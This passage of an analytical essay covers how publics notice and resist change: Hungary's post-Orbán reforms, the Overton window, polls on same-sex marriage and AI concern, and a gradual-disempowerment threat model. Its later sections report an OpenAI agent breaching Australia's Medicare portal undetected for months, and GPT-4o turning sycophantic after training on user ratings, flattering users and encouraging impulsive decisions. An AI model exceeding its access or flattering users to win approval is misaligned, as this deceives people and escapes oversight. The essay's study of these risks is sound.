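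In May 2026 the new government ended the state of emergency, and in June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The government also introduced bills to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office and reform public broadcasting. In July parliament passed a constitutional amendment aimed at removing the president, Tamás Sulyok. ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026) describes him as widely seen as an Orbán loyalist. Sulyok signed the amendment five days later, according to Euronews' *Hungarian president signs constitutional amendment ending own mandate* (2026).

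The July changes also introduced age limits for constitutional judges (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). Fidesz had used judges' ages to change the courts in 2011. Tisza may have better reasons, but a Fidesz voter could reasonably ask why the method was wrong then and acceptable now. The new government faces what Ingham calls the "Democrat's Dilemma". It can leave its opponents' appointees in place, where they can obstruct its reforms, or remove them by methods that many citizens distrust, which weakens people's agreement about which acts deserve resistance. Hispán warned Tisza against replacing one form of political dominance with another.

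There are other losses that no parliamentary majority can reverse. The Central European University had moved most of its teaching to Vienna by the time the EU's top court ruled in its favour. *Népszabadság*, the leading opposition newspaper, stopped printing in 2016. At the end of 2024 Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion in EU money because it had not met the conditions in time. After sixteen years, the youngest voters also cannot remember any other prime minister.

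Public disapproval eventually removed the government, but this depended on conditions that Orbán had left in place: opponents could stand for office and reach voters, officials counted the votes honestly, and the loser accepted the result. Unlike the Americans who voted on an imaginary governor, Hungarians who decided in 2014 or 2018 to wait and see had no guarantee that a later election would be fair enough to remove Orbán. The 2026 election did remove him, but that is weak evidence that waiting was safe.

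## How the range of acceptable opinion moves: immigration and same-sex marriage

Orbán's governments changed Hungary's laws while many Hungarians objected. Sometimes the public's own standards change instead, and a policy that would once have ended a politician's career causes no protest. Commentators often call this a shift in the Overton window, the range of views people can safely support in public. Joseph Overton's own idea differed from what many of them picture, which is a trick for making the public accept the unacceptable by degrees.

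### A think tank explains its job

Overton was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. He developed the idea in the mid-1990s to explain what a think tank was for, and his colleagues named it after him. As Russell (2006) described it in an essay for the center, the possible policies on an issue lie along an upright yardstick, and only a short stretch is politically safe at any time. Overton's usual example was schooling, with a government monopoly at the bottom and full parental choice at the top. In the 1980s a Michigan politician could propose small changes to home schooling but could not seriously suggest charter schools, which are publicly funded but run independently. By 2006 charter schools were well established, and proposing new restrictions on school choice had become risky.

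In Overton's theory, politicians mostly follow the window because voters punish those who stray outside it. The Mackinac Center calls them "more followers than they are leaders". When the television host Glenn Beck said that politicians move the window, the center's president, Lehman (2009), replied that this was rare. In the theory, policy usually follows a change in society, which advocates can encourage by persuading the public. The theory is convenient for the center, whose work is advocacy, and it is hard to refute, since anyone can say after a policy succeeds that the window must have moved.

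Beck's thriller *The Overton Window* came out in 2010 and sold 329,000 copies in six months. According to The New Republic, it helped spread the impression that plotters move the window. One character says they put "a false extreme at both ends" so that the choices in the middle look moderate. Slow Boring's essay *The myth of the Overton Window* calls this a "mutant" version of the idea and compares it to selling an absurdly large soda so that the medium seems reasonable. In this popular version, advocates may not want the policy they argue for, whereas the advocates Overton described do want it and try to convince people that it is good.

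### Whether extreme proposals help milder ones

A model in *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026) suggests how the popular version could work. People in the model are penalized for expressing an attitude outside either of two windows. The "hard" window has a fixed width. The "soft" window runs from the lowest to the highest attitude that a person remembers others expressing, so it is a moving baseline. Suppose attitudes run from −10 to 10, and the highest that anyone remembers hearing is 4. The first person to express a 7 is penalized for going outside the soft window. People who remember hearing it can then express a 5 or a 6 without that penalty, although the penalty for going outside the hard window may still deter them.

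Six survey experiments on American policy give this idea some support. An extreme proposal made the mainstream proposal on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it, but there was no sign that respondents' own preferences on the issue had changed.

People who make extreme proposals tend to lose support. *The Causal Effect of Candidate Extremity on Citizens' Preferences* reports experiments in which 2,006 Americans and 1,999 Israelis judged hypothetical candidates. Candidates who took extreme positions or spoke in a rigid, dogmatic style lost an average of 16 percentage points of support, and people penalized candidates of their own party too. This is compatible with the earlier result if extremists lose support and their moderate allies gain it. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, describes two earlier studies of social movements that found this pattern,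 but calls the wider evidence mixed.

Survey experiments also leave out the other side's reply. Slow Boring argues that activists' calls to abolish the police led Democratic leaders to avoid the subject of police reform, rather than making milder reforms look moderate by contrast. That is one commentator's reading, but such a backlash could easily outweigh a small gain from the contrast.

### Hidden preferences

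People may also keep their views to themselves. Under social pressure, they may state preferences they don't hold, which the economist Timur Kuran calls "preference falsification." He argued that many Soviet citizens in the late 1980s opposed the communist regime but believed that others supported it. People in democracies also misjudge each other's views. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation.

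When people hide their views, a small change can have a large effect. Suppose ten passengers at a bus stop all resent the slower service, but each will complain only after hearing a certain number of others complain. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The first passenger complains, but nobody joins in because the others all need to hear at least two complaints. If one of the 2s were a 1 instead, that passenger would complain next, then the other passenger with a threshold of 2, and then the rest, one by one. It would seem to the bus company that the public had turned against it in a morning, although every passenger had disliked the service all along.

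In an experiment published in 2018, Damon Centola and three colleagues tested how large a minority must be to change a group's convention. Members of online groups of about 20 to 30 people repeatedly paired off and earned money if both chose the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The other members generally switched to the new name if confederates made up at least a quarter of the group, while smaller minorities usually failed. But the participants had no reason to care which name won. People do care about immigration and marriage, so a quarter is not a general rule for changing public opinion.

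### Giving to an anti-immigration group

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) tested whether an election result could change what people were willing to do in public. Between August and October 2018, the researchers offered 1,600 people in the Pittsburgh area an extra dollar to authorize a donation, at no cost to themselves, to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants to reduce legal and illegal immigration. To make the group's stance clear, they quoted its founder, who had written that European-American society needed a European-American majority to persist.

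The researchers told half the participants that Donald Trump had won Pittsburgh's metropolitan area in 2016, and the other half that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county. Both statements were true. They also promised some participants anonymity and hinted to the others that their names might appear beside their decisions on a website for local participants.

| What participants read | Gave when anonymous | Gave when others might find out |
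|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

Learning of Trump's local victory barely changed what people did anonymously, but it removed their reluctance to give in public. The remaining gap between 31% and 33% is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers' model shows why. Suppose someone who favours the group would gain *V* from giving, and believes that a share *P* of the audience agrees. If *M* is the strength of social pressure, that person expects disapproval of *M* × (1 − *P*) and approval of *M* × *P*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

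net pressure against giving = *M* × (1 − 2*P*)

The person donates in public only if *V* is at least as large as this pressure, which falls to zero when *P* is 50%. Participants who read about Clinton guessed, on average, that 42.6% of local voters held anti-immigration views, while those who read about Trump guessed 50.1%, which is about where the pressure disappears. But they made these guesses after deciding about the donation, so some may have adjusted them to justify their decision.

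Since every participant in Pittsburgh read about one winner or the other, we can't tell from that experiment alone whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one. An earlier online experiment, run in the weeks around the 2016 election, helps to distinguish the two. Before the vote, people were less likely to donate if they expected a surveyor to see their decision than if they expected to stay anonymous. After Trump won, that difference disappeared. It also disappeared before the vote among people who were told about Trump's growing popularity.

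An election can reduce the disapproval people face as well as make them bolder. In another experiment, 1,830 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had given to the group. They were more generous to people who had given publicly in an area that Trump had won than to other donors. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that the Democrats thought those who gave publicly there might only be going along with their neighbours.

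The researchers call the donation "xenophobic", a label that many people who want less immigration would dispute. These people may worry about wages or housing and feel that a stigma stopped them from saying so. Their opponents can answer that the founder's words were about ethnicity, and that a stigma against such views helps protect immigrants from abuse. The experiment measured the stigma but did not show whether it was worth keeping.

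### Radical-right parties in parliament

European surveys show a similar reluctance. *Parliamentary Representation and the Normalization of Radical Right Support* (Valentim, 2021) compared official election results with how people later told interviewers they had voted. Only about 80% of the radical-right vote showed up in the surveys, while other parties' voters did not underreport their votes in this way.

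Many countries give seats only to parties that win a legal minimum share of the vote, such as 5%. Valentim compared radical-right parties just above and just below that line, using 80 results from 58 elections in 21 countries. For every ten people who had voted for such a party, four or five more admitted it if the party had narrowly entered parliament than if it had narrowly missed. Centre-right parties showed no similar effect, so people were not simply claiming to have backed a winner. In Britain, about two more in every ten UK Independence Party (UKIP) voters admitted their vote after the party entered the national parliament.

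The effect was stronger in interviews held longer after the election. Valentim takes this as a sign that voters gradually learned that the party had become acceptable, rather than reacting at once to the number of votes it won. This still took far less time than generational change. In an interview with Populism Observer, *Radical Right Between Stigma and Normalization* (2022), Valentim said that people's behaviour changes much faster when they learn what others think than when their own attitudes change.

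Public disapproval is therefore a poor measure of private disapproval. Counting only public donations among the Pittsburgh participants who read about Clinton would have missed a third of those willing to give. Anyone who took silence for consent in the Soviet Union would have missed much of the opposition. A government or campaign that relies on visible objections can expect a backlash that never comes, or be surprised by one when a signal prompts people to voice objections they had kept private.

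These results also complicate Overton's account, because politicians' success changed what people would say, apparently without anyone persuading them first. But the studies measured donations and survey answers, and a party may still be unable to pass its policies even if its voters support it more openly.

### Thirty years of polls on same-sex marriage

Overton's account fits same-sex marriage better. In the early 1990s, writers such as Andrew Sullivan were arguing for it, but few politicians supported it, even among those friendly to gay rights. Barack Obama opposed it as a presidential candidate in 2008 and endorsed it on 9 May 2012, three days after Gallup finished a poll in which 50% of respondents supported it.

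The table shows the percentage of American adults who thought the law should recognize same-sex marriages. The figures come from Gallup (2025) and Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026).

| Poll | Support | Points gained since 1996 | Change over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | 27% | – | – |
| February 1999 | 35% | 8 | – |
| May 2004 | 42% | 15 | – |
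| May 2008 | 40% | 13 | −2 |
| May 2012 | 50% | 23 | +10 |
| May 2016 | 61% | 34 | +11 |
| May 2020 | 67% | 40 | +6 |
| May 2022 | 71% | 44 | +4 |
| May 2024 | 69% | 42 | +2 |
| May 2026 | 65% | 38 | −6 |

Between 1996 and 2022, support for same-sex marriage rose by an average of 1.7 points a year, less than the margin of error of a typical poll. The early figures are uncertain because Gallup changed its wording slightly over the years, and people were more supportive after answering other questions about gay rights. In 2004, 42% were in favour in May after such questions, but only 32% in July without them. These differences are much too small to explain the whole rise.

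Support for same-sex marriage rose partly because young people replaced their elders, but many older Americans probably changed their minds too. In 2025, 60% of Americans aged 55 and over supported it. They had all been at least 26 in 1996, when only 27% of adults did. Secret ballots also shifted, which suggests that the change was more than supporters becoming more willing to speak up. Maine's voters rejected same-sex marriage in 2009 and approved it in 2012.

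Most of the recent decline has been among Republicans, whose support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support slipped to 67% among independents and held at 87% among Democrats. Gallup notes that conservative leaders were campaigning against diversity programmes over the same period. Some Republicans may have changed their minds, while others may have become more willing to admit a view they had always held. Because Gallup interviews people by telephone, it cannot separate the two.

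### Telling drift from persuasion

Most supporters of same-sex marriage see the long rise in public support as learning. In their view, as more gay people came out, others discovered that relatives and colleagues wanted to marry for familiar reasons, and that these marriages took nothing away from anyone else's. Many opponents believe that marriage exists to unite a man and a woman and to give children a mother and a father. They think the public has lost a standard, much as fishers forget how full the sea used to be. Both sides agree that the change was large and gradual, so we cannot judge who is right from its size or pace.

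A more useful test is whether people argued about the change openly, knew its total size, and could still reverse it. A club treasurer who steals slightly more each month fails this test, because he never argues for theft, hides the total, and may have spent the money before anyone finds out. People can apply the test without first agreeing on whether the change was good.

Americans argued about same-sex marriage in legislatures, courts, churches and dozens of state referendums. Opponents object, as Chief Justice John Roberts did in his dissent, that the Supreme Court cut the debate short in 2015 when it required every state to allow such marriages. Some also felt that it had become risky to disagree. Brendan Eich resigned as head of Mozilla in 2014 after an outcry over his donation to a campaign against same-sex marriage. Supporters can reply that gay people had faced much heavier penalties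 for speaking openly, and that courts exist partly to protect minorities from majorities.

Open argument can still lead to an unsound conclusion. The Mackinac Center acknowledges that lies and mistakes can move the window, citing the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which increased support for the war. People need the chance to expose such errors as well as to hear both sides.

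Anyone could look up the total change, since Gallup had published a fixed baseline from 1996, and older people could remember the earlier consensus. But polls measure how many people held a view, not why they held it. A young person who knows that only 27% of adults supported same-sex marriage in 1996 may never have heard a serious argument against it.

Opponents can still campaign and vote, and the fall in support since 2022 shows that opinion can move back. Changing the law is harder, because states could ban same-sex marriage again only after a new Supreme Court decision or a constitutional amendment. The Journal's *Attitudes toward same-sex marriage and transgender issues are shifting, Gallup poll shows* reports that a request to overturn the 2015 ruling reached the court in 2025. The justices declined to hear it that November. More than 800,000 same-sex couples are now married, according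 to Fortune (2026), so a reversal would disrupt many lives. The change looks much more like persuasion than hidden drift, though opponents can reasonably complain about the court's role.

The test is about how a change came about, not whether it was good. In 1967 the Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage, though only about a fifth of Americans told Gallup the following year that they approved of such marriages. Few Americans now think the court was wrong. National Prohibition had far more public debate behind it, since Americans had argued about alcohol for decades before the ban took effect in 1920, but many came to regard it as a serious mistake. They were still able to repeal it in 1933.

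## Whether people would notice losing control to AI, and what has alarmed them so far

Hungarians could still vote Viktor Orbán out after sixteen years, and Americans who dislike same-sex marriage can still campaign against it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, describes how people could lose this power to reverse course without anyone planning a coup or any AI system rebelling. In this account, people hand over work and decisions to AI a little at a time, mostly for good reasons, until they have little say in how their economies, cultures and governments run.

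### Institutions that need people

The argument begins with why institutions serve people at all, however imperfectly. People can vote, strike, boycott a company or shop elsewhere. But Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that institutions need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator has to keep the police on side. In the United States about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

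1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most work, including the thinking that earlier machines left to them.
2. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. A firm that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, an army that waits for human decisions may lose to a faster one, and a lonely person finds an AI companion more patient than most friends.
3. Companies and governments come to depend less on people, so they have less reason to look after them.
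4. The loss spreads from one institution to another. Firms that grow rich from AI can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and so win rules that let them automate further.
5. People's means of objecting weaken. A strike hardly hurts an employer with few human workers, and an automated security force will not refuse to act against a crowd.

Oil states offer a partial precedent. A government funded mainly by oil has less need to tax its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them, because it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. The obvious remedy is to pay everyone an income out of those taxes. This would replace lost wages, but people would then rely on the state for their income while it no longer needed them.

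A made-up example shows why the order of events matters. Suppose people become alarmed enough to strike once AI does a share *b* of all work, but strikes stop working once it does a share *m*. If AI's share grows by *r* a year, then:

time left to act = (*m* − *b*) / *r*

If people become alarmed at 30% and the limit is 50%, growth of 2 percentage points a year gives them ten years to respond. If they become alarmed only at 60%, they have already passed the limit and have no time left to respond.

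The paper's answer to whether people would notice and coordinate to stop all this is "Not necessarily." Most of its reasons concern the last of the four conditions for disapproval to work, which is that people are able to act. People might also fail to judge the change bad. In the milder version, they grow richer, crime falls and public services improve, while the share of decisions they control shrinks. And if they get their news and much of their conversation through AI systems, they may find it harder to learn that others are unhappy too. The case that people would not notice is the least developed of the four.

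Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a similar future in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He feared that AI would pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, at the expense of what people want, such as safety. He thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. He did expect popular movements for reform, but he thought they would be poorly aimed and that countries that slowed down would fall behind.

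### What would have to be true

A group's leverage depends partly on how hard its work is to do without. A few hundred air traffic controllers can halt a country's flights, so people who kept even a small number of indispensable jobs could still strike effectively. The usual reply is that employers would be especially keen to automate those jobs. That is plausible, but it means the argument that people would lose their leverage holds only if AI replaces them nearly everywhere.

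The argument also depends on economic weakness leading to political weakness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy as it grew rich on oil from the 1970s. Defenders of the argument can answer that pensioners have working relatives and that Norway still needs its people for almost everything except oil revenue. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive a windfall.

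Kulveit and colleagues assume that institutions already serve people fairly well. But Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) and found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on US policy once the views of the rich and of organized interests were taken into account. Critics reply that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, so the majority often gets its way regardless. If Gilens and Page are right, disapproval was already a weak safeguard before AI, and people have less influence to lose and less power to defend it.

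Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the first step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, because organizations have to rebuild their routines around it. They expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. That would leave time to notice harms and correct them. They worry more about slow harms, such as growing inequality and mass surveillance, than about a sudden takeover, but see these harms as problems for ordinary politics. However, people are most likely to miss a change spread over decades, because their sense of what is normal shifts along with it.

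Since 2025 the opposite objection, that AI is changing too fast for anyone to miss, has grown stronger. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone whose memory goes back five years is still comparing such systems with a world before ChatGPT, so each new release is another reason for alarm.

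But people lose influence when a bank stops hiring trainees or a ministry lets software settle appeals, not when a company releases a model. Most of these decisions to hand work to AI are small and private. Faster change also leaves less time to respond. If AI's share of work in the example grew by 10 points a year instead of 2, people would have two years to respond instead of ten. Even if the faster pace alarmed them at 20% rather than 30%, they would have only three.

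### A reported halving of public concern

If people were getting used to losing control to AI, polls might show their worry fading as AI spread. One survey result seems to show this. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries by the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI. According to the essay, the survey found that concern about loss of control had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years.

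Seismic's own publications do not support this. The foundation surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025, and one survey cannot show a two-year fall. The press release for Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) lists no such finding, and the only 67% in it is the share of parents who would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI. Four months later, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper written partly by Seismic's staff, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) described concern about loss of control as "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls. According to Futurism, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025 did find that 67% of Americans expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, but that was at the end of the supposed decline. The fall is best ignored until someone produces the two questions behind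 the figures.

Differences in wording or counting can easily create a fall of that size. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in summer 2025 were concerned, with 31% extremely concerned, 27% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Leaving out "somewhat" gives 58%, and counting only "extremely" gives 31%. Two pollsters who counted different answers as concern could therefore report a halving even if nobody had changed their mind.

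Polls that repeat the same question provide better evidence. The table uses Pew Research Center figures from TechSpot (2026), a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), and one by the organization Fathom, reported in Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025). The last row comes from *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which surveyed Swiss residents about seven uses of AI, such as hiring and prisoner release.

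| Poll | View | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Pew | AI will mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI is likely to reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Fathom | Concerned about AI | 30% (2024) | 33% (2025) |
| Swiss study | A given use of AI is "not acceptable at all" | 24% (before ChatGPT) | 30% (after) |

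Surveys differ on how attitudes to AI have changed. Fathom found that positive feeling about AI had also risen slightly. Echelon Insights found American voters, especially young voters, less worried in 2025 than in July 2023. Gallup (2026) reported that attitudes had improved for two years before becoming less positive in 2026. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race than in March 2025. Overall, worry has probably grown, and there is no sign that it has halved.

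The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, shown in the first row of the table, had already reached 52% in Pew's August 2023 survey, up from 38% in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. It was 50% in 2025, according to *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). So concern jumped when people first got to know chatbots, then hardly moved for three years while AI became much more capable. A moving baseline would produce this pattern. But Pew's question offers only three answers (more concerned, more excited, or equally both), so it cannot detect whether people who were already concerned have since become frightened.

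Much of this worry is also shallow. Rethink Priorities found in early 2025 that worry had increased since 2023, but that most US adults still worried about AI only a little or not at all. In Seismic's survey, people ranked AI as a lower concern than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore a complaint shared by most voters if few of them vote on it.

### Data centres and children

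The broadest organized opposition of 2025 and 2026 was to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states were fighting them by 2026. Opponents stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre near them. The objectors mostly complained about water, electricity bills and noise.

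A proposed data centre meets all four conditions for disapproval to work. Residents learn about it from a planning notice before construction starts. They can see how it might affect their bills. They meet at town halls, some of which have moved outdoors to fit everyone in, and the local council can refuse permission. Residents don't need an opinion about AI itself to object, and they might say much the same about a steelworks, although AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025) found more concern about AI's environmental impact than about that of meat production or air travel.

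Harm to a few children also produced a response that years of general warnings about AI had not. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero even when leading researchers warned that AI could cause human extinction, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. Character.AI, a companion chatbot company facing lawsuits over the deaths of other teenagers, later barred under-18s from open-ended chats, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. Search data are a rough guide to opinion, however, and Pew's general measure of concern barely changed over the following year.

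The risk of extinction drew far fewer people. The largest protest by PauseAI, which campaigns on that risk, attracted about 300 people in London in February 2026. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

Experiments have had similar results. Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Participants found messages about jobs and children most compelling and those about extinction least compelling. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms and measured their willingness to act. Extinction scored 14 on an index where environmental harm, the topic that made people most willing to act, scored 100.

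Jobs came top in the American experiment but scored only 58 in the British one. This may be partly because a compelling message doesn't always move people to act. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political problem. They thought it was up to them to retrain. This matters for gradual disempowerment because people who treat each lost job as a private failure will not object together, however many jobs are lost.

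So far, opposition to AI has depended more on how visible a harm is than on how large it is. A teenager's death affects far fewer people than the automation of a profession, but it happens on a known date to a named person. Visibility may not explain the difference, though, because data centres are large as well as visible, campaigners pick issues they expect to win, and nobody has compared two AI harms that differ only in how visible they are. People do care who holds power. In *What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M. found authoritarian control among the top three of 16 worries, along with misinformation and scams, but no event has yet turned this worry into a shared grievance. Even a town that blocks a data centre may keep using the same AI, run from another state.

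### Warning shots

Some AI safety researchers hope for a "warning shot", an incident bad enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. They can take encouragement from Britain, where a teenager, Molly Russell, died after seeing harmful material on Instagram. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than the material she saw. Sceptics point to COVID-19, which killed millions of people and led to little lasting reform. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that political will faded as the virus retreated, whereas people's exposure to AI will keep growing. But growing exposure can also make people used to a danger, as happened at NASA with the burnt O-rings on the space shuttle.

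In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, so it could not object sooner. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Although the harm was small, the breach happened at a specific time, an identifiable company was behind it, and the victim had the power to make laws.

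Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Publishing them lets outsiders notice and object. But if most cases do no lasting damage, readers may come to see new ones as routine.

The resignations of September 2026 complicate the claim that talk of extinction does not alarm people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic with a warning that AI could wipe out humanity and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Coxon's warning was much like earlier ones, but it came from an insider who had given up a job over it, which is more persuasive than a paragraph in a survey. It is too soon to know whether the attention will last. Later that month, AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments with President Trump, but the timing alone is not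 enough to show that the resignation or the Medicare breach led to them.

Politicians' interest had also been building without any single shock. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023. Its author considers only about three of them willing to make some personal sacrifice to push for safety.

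Even an effective warning shot may not alert people to a gradual loss of control. If an agent breaks into a health database, people learn that AI systems can escape control suddenly, and the natural response is better security. They learn little about slower changes, such as a government coming to rely on AI companies for most of its tax revenue, or consulting software before voters. Those changes may never produce an incident to report. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

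## AI assistants: sudden changes that users protested and slow effects on their judgement

A gradual loss of control over whole institutions is hard to study before it happens, but AI assistants can be studied now because hundreds of millions of people already use them. ChatGPT's users have twice made OpenAI reverse a sudden change within days. In April 2025 they objected to an update that made the chatbot flatter them, and in August to the removal of a model that many had grown attached to. Assistants may also change their users slowly, by weakening their skills or confirming mistaken beliefs. Researchers have begun to measure these slow effects and have found that users tend to approve of some conversations that could harm them.

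### Four days of flattery

Both protests were about GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in May 2024. OpenAI began releasing a new version on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Nolan reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (2025) that users complained the bot was sucking up to them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI had never announced the update because it expected the changes to be subtle.

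The update passed most of its checks. It generally did well on automated tests of its personality and of skills such as maths and coding. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users and dangerous subjects, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who talked to the model said it felt slightly off, but like Roger Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they could not quantify their concern. OpenAI trusted the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

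Those ratings had also helped cause the problem. During training, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It included other changes too, such as better use of what the model remembered about each user. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main part of the score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

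A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can do harm together. Suppose the main part of the score gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If the ratings count for a share *w* of the total, the scores are:

honest answer = 8 × (1 − *w*) + 5 × *w* = 8 − 3*w*

flattering answer = 6 × (1 − *w*) + 9 × *w* = 6 + 3*w*

The flattering answer wins once *w* is above one-third. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 7.4 to 6.6. A second change of the same size would also look safe if engineers tested it alone. Together, the two changes raise *w* to 0.4, and the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

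The protest got users the previous version back, but that version had faults too. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Users could see the new flattery by comparing the April update with the previous week's model, but they could not find a fault that both versions shared that way. It is unclear whether they would have accepted the same flattery if it had grown over a year. The April change was large as well as sudden, and perhaps people would have found that much flattery ridiculous even if it had grown gradually.

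### The model that users wanted back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without notice. Old conversations opened in the new model. Complaints filled the company's question-and-answer session on Reddit, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, according to *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025).

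This protest met all four conditions for disapproval to work. Everyone affected lost the same thing on the same day and saw it as a loss. They could read each other's complaints, and those who paid could cancel their subscriptions. But a group can meet all four and still be defending something that is bad for it.

Many protesters objected because OpenAI had taken away a tool they worked with. One user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative writing and roleplay, and found GPT-5 different enough to disrupt that work. Others depended on GPT-4o for comfort. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited the model with helping them through anxiety and depression. In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman was uneasy about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged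 away from their longer term well-being".

The best evidence against GPT-4o comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations from GPT-4o and a newly updated GPT-5. OpenAI reported that the new model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses to people with serious symptoms such as psychosis, 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer to people who seemed emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

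However, GPT-4o's defenders were offered an earlier version of GPT-5 in August. In OpenAI's automated tests, that version behaved as intended in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations and 50% of those about emotional reliance, compared with 92% and 97% for the October version. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's scores, so we cannot tell from these tests whether the switch in August made vulnerable users any safer. The company also wrote the standards, chose conversations likely to go wrong, and found that the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

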